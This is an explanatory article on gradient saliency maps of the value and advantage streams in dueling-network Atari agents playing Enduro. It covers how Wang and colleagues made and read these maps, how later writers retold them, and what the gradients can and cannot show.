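# Saliency maps of the value and advantage streams in Atari agents

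## Atari agents, value and advantage, and saliency maps

A saliency map is a heatmap that scores each pixel or region of a neural network's input by its influence on one chosen output. Researchers first made these maps for networks that label photographs, and later for agents, which are programs that choose actions in an environment, such as a video game, and learn from the rewards that follow. Wang, Schaul and colleagues at Google DeepMind published saliency maps for the racing game Enduro in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015). They had built a dueling network, which separately estimates how good a situation is and how much better one action is than another. They interpreted the maps as a sign that the first estimate depends on the road and the second on cars immediately ahead.

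### Enduro

Activision released Enduro for the Atari 2600 in 1983. The player drives a racing car along a winding road, using the joystick to steer and brake and a button to accelerate. Rival cars appear as small shapes at the horizon and grow as the player catches up with them. According to the game's manual, *National Enduro Rules and Regulations* (1983), the player must pass 200 cars on the first day and 300 on every later day, and the game ends if the player has not met the quota by daybreak. Hitting another car loses more time than running onto the roadside, so the manual advises choosing the roadside when the player can't avoid both.

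Much of what changes on the screen has little to do with the next steering decision. The light changes from dawn through to night, when only the tail lights of other cars are visible. Fog shortens the view and leaves less time to react, and ice makes the car respond more slowly to steering. With each new day, the other cars drive faster and spread out more across the road. An instrument panel shows an odometer, the day and, in its lower right corner, the number of cars still to pass, which drops by one with each overtaking.

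A human player's score consists of the mileage and the day. According to Farama's *Enduro*, the documentation of the version that researchers use today, an agent instead earns one point for each vehicle it overtakes. The counter is therefore the only number on the panel that changes in step with the agent's reward. The same page lists nine actions, which include steering, accelerating, braking, some combinations of these, and doing nothing.

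### Learning from pixels and reward

Nobody programs these rules into the agent. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced the first deep Q-network and tested it on seven games, including Enduro. The network received the screen image, the change in score, a signal when the game ended and the set of possible actions, but had no access to the game program's internal state. It had to learn by trial and error that a certain patch of pixels is a car and that running into it is bad.

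An Atari screen measures 210 by 160 pixels and refreshes 60 times a second, and training on the raw frames took too much computation. Mnih and colleagues therefore turned each frame grey, shrank it and cropped it to an 84 by 84 pixel square that roughly covered the playing area. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015), whose set-up the dueling team followed closely, describes a rescaled grey image of the same size. These details matter when reading a saliency map, because a counter removed by preprocessing cannot influence the network's output.

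The network receives the last four of these frames at once, as a stack. Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, explain why using the tennis-like game Pong, where a single screen shows the ball's position but not its direction. They looked through the 49 games then in common use and could not find one in which four frames left out something essential. In Enduro, a single frame shows a rival car, and a sequence of frames shows how fast the gap is closing. Here, "state" means this stack of four frames. It holds 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 brightness values and covers about a quarter of a second of play, since such agents usually process only every third or fourth frame. A network with no other memory can detect progress towards the quota, or the approach of nightfall, only from the counter and the scenery in those frames.

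The agent's aim is to collect reward, with later reward counting for less. If r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards from now on, the quantity to maximise is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ, the discount factor, is usually a little below 1. With γ = 0.99, a car passed a hundred decisions from now counts for about 0.37 of a car passed at once. If each decision lasts four frames, a hundred decisions take less than seven seconds. Cars at the horizon therefore matter to the sum, while the end of the day matters much less until it is close.

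A Q-value is the network's estimate of this discounted sum if the agent takes a particular action now. The 2026 textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still describes the classic design: three convolutional layers, which scan the picture with small learned filters, then a layer of 512 units, then one output for each action. In Enduro, the network outputs nine Q-values for each state. The agent takes the action with the highest Q-value, called the greedy action, except when it picks at random to explore. Training adjusts the network's weights to bring the Q-value of the action taken closer to a target, which is the reward that followed plus γ times the highest Q-value in the next state.

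By 2015 the method had produced networks that played Enduro well. Wang and colleagues list scores of 0 for random play, 729 for an earlier deep Q-network, 860.5 for a human player and 2,258.2 for their dueling network. The Enduro maps presumably come from a network that plays the game well, so we need not attribute their patterns to poor play.

### Value and advantage

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The value of a state, V(s), is the average of its Q-values, each weighted by how often the policy takes that action. The advantage of an action, A(s,a), is what remains when one subtracts the value from the Q-value, so that

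Q(s,a) = V(s) + A(s,a).

Suppose a driver has only three actions and picks each equally often. The figures below are invented and give the discounted number of cars the driver can expect to pass.

| | Q left | Q straight | Q right | V | A left | A straight | A right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car close ahead | 9 | 3 | 6 | 6 | +3 | −3 | 0 |
| Open road | 9.9 | 10.2 | 9.9 | 10 | −0.1 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

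The value is lower when a car is close ahead, because a crash has become likely, but only the advantages show that the best action is to go left. On the open road all three advantages are near zero, so the choice of action hardly matters. The action gap, the difference between the best and the second-best Q-value, is 3 in the top row and 0.3 in the bottom row. Real gaps can be far smaller relative to the value. In the submarine game Seaquest, Wang and colleagues measured an average gap of about 0.04 where the average value was about 15.

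The value and advantages depend on the policy. For a driver who always takes the greedy action, the value with the car close ahead is 9, and the advantages become 0, −6 and −3. The differences between the actions stay the same, and only those differences affect the choice. The car ahead changes both value and advantage. The definitions don't assign the far road to value and the near road to advantage, so if a trained network divides the screen that way, it is a finding about that network.

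Many later saliency studies use actor-critic agents, which have a separate output for the policy. A Q-learning agent computes only Q-values and takes the action with the largest one. Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained actor-critic networks with two kinds of output on top of shared layers. The actor gives a probability for each action, and the critic estimates the state's value. After a few steps of play, the training procedure adds up the rewards collected, adds the discounted value of the state reached, and subtracts the value of the starting state. The result estimates the advantage of the action taken. Training makes that action more probable in such states if the estimate is positive and less probable if it is negative.

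The critic thus closely resembles the value stream in a dueling network. The actor resembles the advantage stream less closely, because it outputs preferences among actions rather than amounts of reward, and the advantage is used only to train it. Heatmaps of an actor and an advantage stream therefore describe different quantities, even where both highlight the same car.

### Three families of saliency map

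*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviewed more than 250 papers. Most methods that explain an agent's decision by ranking the features of its input use saliency maps. These techniques came from image classification, and most of those used on Atari agents belong to one of three families.

Gradient saliency goes back to Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They wanted to rank the pixels of a photograph by their influence on a classifier's score for a label such as "dog". If the score were a weighted sum of the pixels, the size of each weight would settle the matter. A deep network is not a weighted sum, but very close to any given image I₀ it behaves roughly like one:

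S(I) ≈ w·I + b, with w = ∂S/∂I at I₀.

The map shows the absolute value of w at each pixel, and computing it takes a single backward pass through the network. A pixel is bright on the map if a tiny change in its brightness would raise or lower the score a lot. The map doesn't show which, because the absolute value discards the sign. Simonyan and colleagues also had some evidence that the bright areas fall on the relevant objects. They used the maps to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 image-recognition contest and reached an error of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, although their network was trained without object locations.

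Perturbation saliency makes a visible change to an image and measures how the network's output changes. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square across photographs and recorded the classifier's output at each position. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply, and if the ball in the picture stayed uncovered, the network classified the photograph as "tennis ball". However, a grey square adds a new object with its own edges to the image. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) therefore blurred small regions of the screen instead, and drew separate maps for the actor and critic. They had found gradient maps of Atari agents hard to interpret, and suspected that the gradient often points towards images that no game would display. Perturbation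 takes more computation than gradient maps because each position on the map needs a separate run of the network.

Relevance propagation divides a network's output score among the input pixels. In the basic example given by Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, each unit passes its share of the score back to the units that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed, until the whole score is distributed over the pixels. The total stays the same from layer to layer, and a pixel can receive a negative share. Bach and colleagues acknowledge that different sharing rules can satisfy these conditions and give different maps. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, applied the method to agents playing Pinball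 and Breakout. They write that, unlike gradients, relevance propagation explains the output of the function "rather than its local variation".

The families of saliency methods can disagree even on a network with only two input pixels. Let the output be 2x₁ + 0.5x₂, with a dark pixel x₁ = 0.1 and a bright pixel x₂ = 1, so that the output is 0.7. The gradient is 2 for the dark pixel and 0.5 for the bright one, so the gradient map highlights the dark pixel. Blacking out the dark pixel lowers the output by 0.2, and blacking out the bright one lowers it by 0.5, so the perturbation map highlights the bright pixel. Relevance propagation also assigns 0.2 and 0.5, which add up to the full 0.7. All three maps are correct, but they measure different things, and in a deep network the perturbation and relevance maps may also differ from each other.

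### What "attention" means

In the dueling paper, Wang and colleagues write that the advantage stream learns to "pay attention only when there are cars immediately in ...". Greydanus and colleagues write about what their agents "attend to". Both papers use these phrases to mean that a region has high saliency in a map the researchers computed from the trained network. The network does not produce this map while it plays.

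The dueling network has only convolutional and fully connected layers, but some other networks contain attention layers. An attention layer calculates weights for the parts of its input and uses them to mix those parts. Because the network calculates these weights itself, a researcher can read them without a saliency method, though what they reveal about the final output is a separate question.

Saliency maps also differ from records of human gaze. An eye tracker records where a player's eyes point, and because people see fine detail only near the centre of their vision, gaze affects which information the player gets. An Atari network receives all 28,224 brightness values at every decision, including those from regions that stay dark on the saliency map.

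These meanings are easy to confuse. A gradient map that is bright near the horizon shows only that small changes in brightness there would change the value stream's output. Saying that the value stream "attends to the horizon" also implies that the network distinguishes cars from scenery and uses the cars to anticipate what comes next, as a driver watching for traffic would. The network may do both, but the map alone doesn't show that it does.

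## How the Enduro maps were made and what was reported

Wang and colleagues published the final version of their 2015 paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in June 2016. They wanted a network that existing Q-learning algorithms could train without change. The dueling network therefore takes the same stack of frames as the earlier deep Q-network and outputs the same list of Q-values, differing only in the layers between.

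### Shared filters and separate streams

The network starts with three convolutional layers, which Wang and colleagues kept unchanged from the earlier network. The first has 32 filters of 8 by 8 pixels, which move across the frame four pixels at a time. The second has 64 filters of 4 by 4, moving in steps of two, and the third has 64 filters of 3 by 3, moving in steps of one. These layers reduce an 84 by 84 frame to a 7 by 7 grid with 64 numbers at each position, so 3,136 numbers describe the state where the network divides.

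Both streams receive all 3,136 numbers and pass them through their own fully connected layers of 512 units. The value stream then ends in a single output and the advantage stream in one output for each action, which makes nine in Enduro. Nothing in this architecture assigns the horizon to one stream and nearby cars to the other. Neither stream has its own training target, since the only error signal comes from the Q-values after the streams have rejoined. Both streams send that signal back into the shared filters, and Wang and colleagues multiply the combined signal by 1/√2 as it enters them to make training more stable.

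### Recombining value and advantage

The obvious way to rejoin the streams is to add their outputs, following the definition of advantage. This is equation 7 in the published paper:

Q(s,a) = V(s) + A(s,a)  (7)

Here V and A are the outputs of the two streams, and addition alone doesn't ensure that they are a true value and true advantages. The invented driver from the earlier table has Q-values of 9 for left, 3 for straight and 6 for right when a car is close ahead. A value of 6 with advantages of +3, −3 and 0 gives these Q-values, but so does a value of 106 with advantages of −97, −103 and −100. Training compares only the Q-values with their targets, so it doesn't favor either split. Wang and colleagues also report that networks using plain addition performed poorly in practice.

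One remedy is to subtract the highest advantage from all of them:

Q(s,a) = V(s) + (A(s,a) − max A(s,a′))  (8)

where the maximum runs over all actions a′. The best action now contributes zero, so V(s) has to equal the highest Q-value. For the driver that is 9, the correct value for an agent that always takes the greedy action.

Wang and colleagues chose a different rule for their experiments and subtracted the mean:

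Q(s,a) = V(s) + (A(s,a) − mean A(s,a′))  (9)

Averaging both sides over all the actions makes the bracket zero, so V(s) equals the plain average of the Q-values. For the driver, this gives the figures in the earlier table, which apply to someone who picks every action equally often, although the agent plays greedily. Wang and colleagues accept that the two outputs lose their original meaning and are off by a constant. That constant is the same for every action within a state but changes from state to state. In the invented table, it is 3 with a car close ahead and 0.2 on the open road.

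Equation 9 makes training more stable than equation 8. Suppose training raises the raw advantage of "left", the best action, by 1 and changes nothing else. Under equation 8, the maximum also rises by 1, so the Q-value of "left" stays at 9 and the other two each drop by 1. The other outputs therefore have to compensate whenever the estimate for the best action changes. Under equation 9, the mean rises by only a third, so "left" gains two thirds and the others each lose one third. With nine actions, the others would each lose only a ninth.

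Subtracting the same number from every advantage doesn't change their order, so the action with the highest advantage is also the greedy action. A trained agent can therefore choose its moves from the advantage stream alone.

### From derivative to red overlay

Wang and colleagues computed the maps with the gradient method of Simonyan and colleagues, replacing the score for a photograph's label with the output of a stream. For the value map, they took the derivative of the value output with respect to every brightness value in the stack of frames and discarded the sign:

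value map = |∇ₛ V(s)|

The advantage stream has nine outputs, so they first had to pick one. They took the action a\* with the highest advantage in that state and differentiated its output:

advantage map = |∇ₛ A(s, a\*)|

The formula uses the stream's raw output, before equation 9 subtracts the mean, and this affects what the map can show. The choice of a\* also affects the videos that accompany the paper. If the best action is "left" in one frame and "right" in the next, the map is computed from a different output, so its pattern may change even where the picture hardly does. One of the paper's ICML reviewers called the video interesting but asked which action was "being evaluated for saliency" on the right half of the screen. The formula uses the action with the highest advantage, but a viewer would need a label on each frame to know which of the nine actions that was.

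The result has one number for every pixel of every frame in the stack, but a printed picture can show only one number at each position. Simonyan and colleagues had a similar problem with colour photographs and kept the largest of the three derivatives for red, green and blue. Wang and colleagues don't say how they dealt with the stacked frames.

Wang and colleagues also do not say how they converted derivatives into shades of red, which affects how a faint map compares with a bright one. If each map had its own scale, with its largest derivative drawn in full red, a faint-looking map would mean only that high saliency was confined to a few pixels. If all the maps shared a scale, a faint map would mean that the derivatives were small, as Wang and colleagues' explanation of the advantage maps requires.

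The overlay puts the grey game frame in the green and blue channels of a colour image and the saliency map in the red channel. A pixel with no saliency appears blue-green. High saliency appears red on the dark road, but on a bright object it can appear light grey, because all three channels are equal where, for example, the frame's brightness and the saliency are both 0.8. Saliency is therefore easier to see on dark parts of the screen than on bright ones, such as white digits.

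### Two moments of play

The published figure shows a value map and an advantage map for each of two moments in one trained network's play. Wang and colleagues describe three of the four maps in their text.

| | Value map | Advantage map |
|---|---|---|
| No car in front | Bright on the road, especially at the horizon, and on the score | Faint |
| Car immediately in front | No separate description | Bright |

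The missing description matters because a nearby car should affect the value too, as it does in the invented table. If the value map also lit up around the near car, the two streams would overlap just when the advantage stream became active. The caption describes the value stream's focus as "the road", which would fit either case.

The paper explains the value map's focus on the horizon by saying that new cars appear there and could affect future performance. This is plausible, since cars at the horizon still affect the discounted sum of future rewards. For the advantage map, the paper argues that the choice of action is "practically irrelevant" when no car is in front and very relevant when one is. "Irrelevant" is a little strong, since the nine actions include braking, which slows the car even on an empty road. But a single decision lasts a fraction of a second, and the agent can correct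 it at the next one.

The paper does not explain why the score is bright in the map. The brightness does confirm that the instrument panel survived preprocessing. The network may use the counter of cars still to pass to track progress through the day, or it may rely on the counter for less sensible reasons, and the map would look the same in both cases.

Wang and colleagues did not count how often the pattern held over a whole game or repeat the maps with a second trained network. The videos contain many more frames than the printed figure, but a viewer still has to judge them by eye.

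### The design argument

The maps first appear in the paper's introduction, where they illustrate the reason for using two streams. The paper argues that many states do not require an estimate of every action's value. In Enduro, for example, knowing whether to go left or right matters only when a collision is close. But the value of the state matters everywhere, because Q-learning builds its training targets from the network's own estimates for the next state. An error in the estimated value of an empty stretch of road therefore spreads to the states that lead to it.

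A dueling network learns more about the state from each experience. Suppose that training could adjust the ten stream outputs directly, and that the Q-value of the action just taken is too low. A gradient step that raises the state value by 0.09 also raises the advantage of the action taken by 0.08 and lowers each of the other eight advantages by 0.01. The Q-value of the action taken then rises by 0.17, and each of the others rises by 0.08. The same kind of step on the nine outputs of a single-stream network would change only the output for the action taken.

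The contrast is less clean in real training, which adjusts weights. In the version submitted to ICML, Wang and colleagues wrote that in a single-stream network the values of all other actions "remain untouched" by an update. A reviewer objected that an update also changes the layers the actions share, so it generally changes the predictions for all of them. The objection is correct, but the main idea still holds, because the dueling network has an output specifically for what the actions have in common, and every update trains it.

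Wang and colleagues tested this idea in a small artificial world where they could calculate the true Q-values. An agent had to travel from one end to the other of three connected corridors, two with 10 positions and one with 50, to get the largest reward. They compared how well a dueling network and a single-stream network estimated the Q-values of a fixed, almost optimal policy. With five actions, both networks learned at about the same speed. When the researchers added copies of the "do nothing" action, bringing the total to 10 and then 20, the dueling network did better, by a margin that grew with the number of actions. This is direct evidence that a shared value helps when many actions have similar consequences. The experiment used no images or saliency maps, so it doesn't show which parts of a screen the two streams use.

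The small action gap in Seaquest was another argument for separate streams. When the gap is so small relative to the value, a little noise in training can reverse the order of the two best actions. A network with separate streams can represent the small differences between actions apart from the large value they share.

### The scores in Enduro

The 2016 Atari results were strong, and Enduro was among the games with a large gain. Wang and colleagues' baseline was a single-stream network trained by double Q-learning, which reduces overestimation by using one copy of the network to choose the next action and another to evaluate it. They also combined both designs with prioritized replay, which repeats the experiences with the largest prediction errors more often during training. The table gives Enduro scores under two kinds of start. In the first, the game begins normally except for up to 30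 "do nothing" actions. In the second, the agent takes over at points sampled from a human expert's play, so that it can't succeed by repeating a memorised sequence of moves.

| | Normal start | Start from human play |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 860.5 | 740.2 |
| Single stream, double Q-learning | 1,211.8 | 1,216.6 |
| Dueling | 2,258.2 | 2,077.4 |
| Single stream, prioritized replay | 2,093.0 | 1,831.0 |
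| Dueling, prioritized replay | 2,306.4 | 2,223.9 |

Part of the gap between 1,212 and 2,258 may not come from the two streams. Wang and colleagues also limited the size of the gradients when training the dueling network, but not the baseline, and the dueling network had more units. One ICML reviewer asked whether the extra capacity could account for the gains. To separate these influences, Wang and colleagues retrained the single-stream network with the same gradient limit and 1,024 units in its first fully connected layer, which gave it about as many parameters as the dueling network. The dueling network did as well or better in 43 of 57 games, so the architecture seems to help in general. They did not publish this control's scores for individual games, so its Enduro score is unknown.

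The dueling architecture didn't help in every game. In Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, the dueling network scored 0 from the normal start, while the baseline scored 33.3. All three ICML reviewers asked why some games got worse.

A large gain in score would not confirm the interpretation of the maps, even if it came entirely from the architecture. The agent chooses its actions from the advantage stream alone, so the value stream affects the score only through training. After training, replacing the value output with any fixed number would leave the agent's play and its score of 2,258 unchanged, but the value map would be completely dark.

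The advantage map gets little more support. A good score implies that the advantage stream distinguishes good actions from bad ones often enough, which in Enduro must involve nearby cars in some way. But the stream could still be sensitive to other things on an open road. The single-stream network with prioritized replay scored 2,093, so a network can play Enduro nearly as well without the separate value and advantage streams that the maps depict.

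### How the claim changed in retelling

The paper's claim about the advantage stream varies in strength. In the introduction, Wang and colleagues write that on a clear road the stream "does not pay much attention to the visual input". In the experiments section, they write that it "cares more about cars that are on an immediate collision course". In the caption, they write that it has learned to pay attention *only* when cars are immediately in front, "so as to avoid collisions". The first two versions describe a difference of degree, which is what a faint map and a bright map can show. The caption turns this into a rule and adds a purpose. It also describes the value stream as focusing on the road, without mentioning the horizon or the score.

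Later writers often worked from the caption, which leaves out the score. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) catalogued 46 claims that researchers had based on saliency maps of agents. It took the caption as the dueling paper's claim and recorded that no experiment had evaluated that claim. Leaving out the score makes the value map look more like a sensible driver's view of the road, and it omits the one observation that Wang and colleagues had left unexplained.

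Other retellings keep the detail but make broader claims than the original. *DQN* (2019), an online tutorial, includes the score and the horizon but says the value function "always" attends to them, which generalises from two frames. The survey *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the maps as a way to "demonstrate and validate" the network's behaviour. It also says the advantage stream "does not attend to any features" on a clear road, whereas the original says it does not pay much attention.

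Nadali and Ebadzadeh (2021), in *Maximum Entropy Dueling Network Architecture in Atari Domain*, went further and described the size of the output instead of its gradient. Their caption to the same figure says that the advantage part of the network "gets high numeric values when a crash is imminent". But a bright gradient map doesn't mean that the output is large. If an output stays at 3 whatever a pixel's brightness, its derivative is 0 and the map is dark at that pixel, even though the output is high. If an output is five times the brightness of a nearly black pixel, say 0.01, it is only 0.05, but its derivative is 5 and the map is bright there.

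Nadali and Ebadzadeh also restate later that the action chosen by a greedy policy has an advantage of zero. By that definition, the chosen action's advantage can never be high, including before a crash. Under equation 9 it can be high, as in the invented example, where "left" has an advantage of +3 when a car is close ahead. Finding out whether it was high in Enduro would require printing the advantage values.

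## What the gradient of a value or advantage stream can show

Algebra alone is enough to test part of the Enduro interpretation, because a derivative has an exact meaning and Wang and colleagues published the equations that combine the two streams. Anything that follows from those equations holds for any dueling network of this design, whatever its weights, but it is not a published finding about the agent that produced the Enduro maps.

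### Sensitivity and contribution

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, use an example about money. A model predicts someone's capital in ten years from two investments:

C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂

Suppose each dollar put into one investment returns $1.05 and each dollar put into another returns $10. The gradient of the final total is therefore much larger for the second. But if a person has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first contributes $105,000 of the final $115,000. The gradient shows where the next dollar would add the most, but not how much each investment contributed to the total.

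A gradient saliency map shows how much a stream's output would change if each pixel changed slightly. This differs from how much the horizon contributes to the current value, which has to be measured against a comparison image, such as the same road without cars.

The restriction to tiny changes matters in Enduro because the game never shows a digit that is one percent brighter. When the player overtakes a car and the counter drops from 200 to 199, whole strokes switch between light and dark. A car's many pixels also change together, and for small changes the effect on the output is the sum of each pixel's derivative times its change. Suppose a car covers ten pixels, with a derivative of +3 at five of them and −3 at the other five. All ten look equally bright on the map, but making the whole car 0.1 brighter changes the output by 1.5 − 1.5 = 0.

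The derivative of a stream's output with respect to one pixel is the effect of changing that pixel while holding the others fixed, and anyone with the network can check it by running the network again. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) warns that gradient-based methods measure associations, which become causal effects only under assumptions about how the data arise. This warning seems too strict for a single pixel, but it does apply to events in the game. A car ahead alters many pixels over several frames, and no single derivative gives the output the network would have produced without the car.

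### Lost signs and flat regions

The absolute value discards the gradient's sign, which matters in this game. The agent gains a point if it overtakes a distant car but loses time if it hits the car. The value output might therefore rise or fall when a car appears at the horizon, and the map would be equally red in both cases. Wang and colleagues' explanation, that a new car could affect future performance, fits both cases. Ancona and colleagues left this kind of saliency map out of their comparison of methods because it can't separate evidence for an output from evidence against it. A map in two colours would have kept the sign without extra computation, but to interpret it a viewer would still have to know whether a car is lighter or darker than the road behind it.

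A derivative can also be zero at a pixel that matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

where ReLU leaves positive numbers as they are and replaces negative ones with zero. As x goes from 0 to 1, f rises from 0 to 1, and then it stays there. At x = 2 the derivative is 0, yet f would fall to 0 if x did. The unit is saturated. Wang and colleagues placed ReLUs between all adjacent layers of the dueling network, so it can have flat stretches like this one.

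The faint advantage map on an open road is hard to interpret because the gradient at a pixel can be zero even when the output depends on that pixel. Suppose the stream's output for "left" is 3 × ReLU(x − 0.5), where x is the brightness of a pixel just ahead of the player. On a dark, empty road x is 0.1, so the output and its derivative are both 0. If a car raises x to 0.9, the output becomes 1.2. The pixel's darkness keeps the output at zero on the empty road, but the map doesn't highlight the pixel until a car brightens it. A faint map could therefore mean either that the stream doesn't use the road or that its output is low because the road is clear.

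Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients as a remedy. The method averages the derivative along a straight path from a baseline image to the actual one and multiplies the average by the difference between the two. In their example, the derivative of f is 1 for the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half. The average is 0.5, and multiplying by 2 gives 1, the full change in f.

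The result of integrated gradients depends on the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image for object recognition, but a black pixel would then score zero however much the output depended on it, which is a problem in a game with dark roads. For a claim about cars, an image of the empty road would be a better baseline. Sarpong and Commey conclude from their survey that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method", and moving from plain to integrated gradients exchanges one assumption for another.

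### The value stream gives an average

The value output has a definite meaning under equation 9. Once the mean is subtracted, the advantages add up to zero, so the value output is the average of the Q-values over the n actions, not the highest Q-value:

The state value V(s) = (1/n) Σ Q(s,a) is the mean of the Q-values over the n actions. Nagarajan, Daley and colleagues (2026) derive the same average in *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions*. They conclude that the dueling network splits the Q-values into their mean and each action's difference from that mean, despite calling these parts "value" and "advantage".

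*VA-learning as a more efficient alternative to Q-learning* (Tang, Munos and colleagues, 2023) shows that if the Q-values in this average belong to one policy and the weights come from another, the average is the reward expected from following the second policy for one step and the first policy after that. In Enduro, if the Q-values are accurate, V(s) is therefore the reward the agent can expect if it picks one of the nine actions at random and then plays greedily. One random action lasts a fraction of a second, so it makes little difference on an open road but might cause a crash when the agent is just behind another car.

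The value map inherits this averaging, because the derivative of an average is the average of the derivatives:

∇V(s) = (1/n) Σ ∇Q(s,a)

It mixes in the sensitivities of actions that the agent would never take in that state, such as steering into the car ahead.

A different rule for joining the streams would produce a different value map from the same Q-values. *An Analysis of Action-Value Temporal-Difference Methods That Learn State Values* (Daley, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025) points out that subtracting the mean is one way to make the split unique. Daley and colleagues removed the subtraction and penalised large outputs instead. For the invented driver with Q-values of 9, 3 and 6, the split with the smallest sum of squared outputs has a value of 4.5, while subtracting the mean gives 6 and subtracting the maximum gives 9. Their version learned faster than the ordinary dueling network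 in five simplified Atari-style games, so performance gives no reason to treat the mean as the natural choice.

A researcher can draw a value map for a single-stream Q-network by averaging its Q-values and taking the derivative of the average. If that map also highlighted the horizon and the score, the pattern would have little to do with the dueling design. The comparison would be worth making because the design's benefits have become less certain. The dueling network did not outperform the single-stream one when Nagarajan and colleagues retrained both on 57 Atari games, with five runs per game and a more modern training set-up.

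### An undetermined part in the advantage stream

The raw advantage stream has no such fixed meaning. Take any trained dueling network and add the same quantity c(s), which may depend on the screen, to every advantage output:

A′(s,a) = A(s,a) + c(s)

The mean advantage also rises by c(s), so subtracting it gives

A′(s,a) − mean A′(s,a′) = A(s,a) − mean A(s,a′).

All the Q-values stay the same in every state, and so does the greedy action a\*. But the derivative of the raw output becomes

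∇A′(s,a\*) = ∇A(s,a\*) + ∇c(s).

Since c can be any differentiable function of the input, it can add any pattern of derivatives without changing the agent's actions. If c depends only on the digits of the car counter, the advantage map can highlight the counter even when the agent's choices don't depend on it. If c is minus the highest raw advantage, the output for the greedy action is zero in every state, so its map is completely dark.

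Subtracting the mean removes the ambiguity between the two streams that plain addition leaves, but adding the same function of the state to every raw advantage still leaves the Q-values unchanged. This matters for what Sundararajan and colleagues call "implementation invariance", the requirement that two networks with the same outputs for all inputs get identical attributions. Derivatives of a network's outputs satisfy it, and so does the value map, because V is an average of those outputs. Two networks with identical Q-values can still have different advantage maps, because the raw advantage is an intermediate quantity.

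Training doesn't determine the part that all nine raw advantages share. An error in one Q-value reaches the raw advantages in proportions of 8/9 for the action taken and −1/9 for each of the other eight, which add up to zero. Plain gradient descent therefore leaves the average of the nine sets of weights in the stream's last layer exactly where random initialisation put it, and the shared part is a random mixture of whatever the 512 units before that layer have learned. Training methods that adapt the step size for each weight let this average drift, but they don't push it towards any particular value. The shared part may be small in practice, because the average of nine independent random weights is typically about a third the size of a single weight, while training enlarges the differences between actions. Its size in the Enduro network has to be measured.

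The published formula for the advantage map, read literally, has this problem. The centred advantage would avoid it:

centred advantage map = |∇(A(s,a\*) − mean A(s,a′))| = |∇(Q(s,a\*) − V(s))|

Adding c(s) doesn't change it, because c(s) cancels out. If Wang and colleagues' code differentiated this quantity, the maps don't have this ambiguity.

### A screen with one pixel

A network with one input pixel and three actions makes these results concrete. Let x be the brightness at the place where a car appears, with 0 for an empty road, and let

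V = 10 − 4x

with advantages of 2x for left, −x for right and −x for staying in place. These advantages already average zero, so the Q-values are 10 − 2x for left and 10 − 5x for the other two. Whenever x is above 0, the agent goes left. The table shows a car that is barely visible and one at full brightness.

| | x = 0.01 | x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Q left | 9.98 | 8 |
| Q right and Q stay | 9.95 | 5 |
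| Action gap | 0.03 | 3 |
| Value map | 4 | 4 |
| Size of the greedy value's gradient | 2 | 2 |
| Advantage map | 2 | 2 |
| Advantage map after subtracting 2x from every advantage | 0 | 0 |

The value map has a value of 4, while the value of the agent's actual policy, 10 − 2x, has a gradient of size 2. The map shows twice the car's actual effect because it includes two actions that would go badly.

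Subtracting 2x from all three advantages changes them from 2x, −x and −x to 0, −3x and −3x. The centred advantages, the Q-values and the agent's behaviour stay the same, but the advantage map drops from 2 to 0.

The example also tests Wang and colleagues' explanation that the map is faint on an open road because the choice of action is practically irrelevant there. At x = 0.01 the choice is nearly irrelevant, since the Q-values are almost 10 and differ by only 0.03, but the advantage map still has a value of 2, the same as when the car is at full brightness. Centring the advantages wouldn't change this, because they are already centred. The definition of the map doesn't imply that it is faint when the choice is irrelevant, because the map measures the slopes of the advantages rather than the differences between them.

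The advantage map can also be 0 when the choice of action matters a good deal. Suppose the advantages stop changing at half brightness, so that x in their formulas becomes the smaller of x and 0.5. At x = 0.9, the advantages are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The action gap is 1.5, but the map is 0 because the advantages no longer change with x.

A weaker version of the explanation holds. If the centred advantages stay within 0.01 of zero as a pixel varies from 0 to 1, their average slope can't exceed 0.02. So if the choice of action doesn't matter at any value of a pixel, the saliency there must be low, at least on average. This argument is reasonable for the sky but poor for the road just ahead, where a brighter pixel may mean a car, which would make the choice of action matter.

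Anyone who wants to know whether the choice matters in a given state can print the action gap, which needs no map.

### The same freedom in image classifiers

*Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) identifies a similar problem in image classifiers, the models for which researchers first developed gradient saliency. A classifier computes a score, called a logit, for each label. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Adding the same function g(x) to every logit multiplies each exponential by e^g(x), which cancels in the division. The probabilities and the training loss don't change, but the gradient of every logit changes by ∇g(x). Simonyan and colleagues' method differentiates these logits. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that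 individual logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own".

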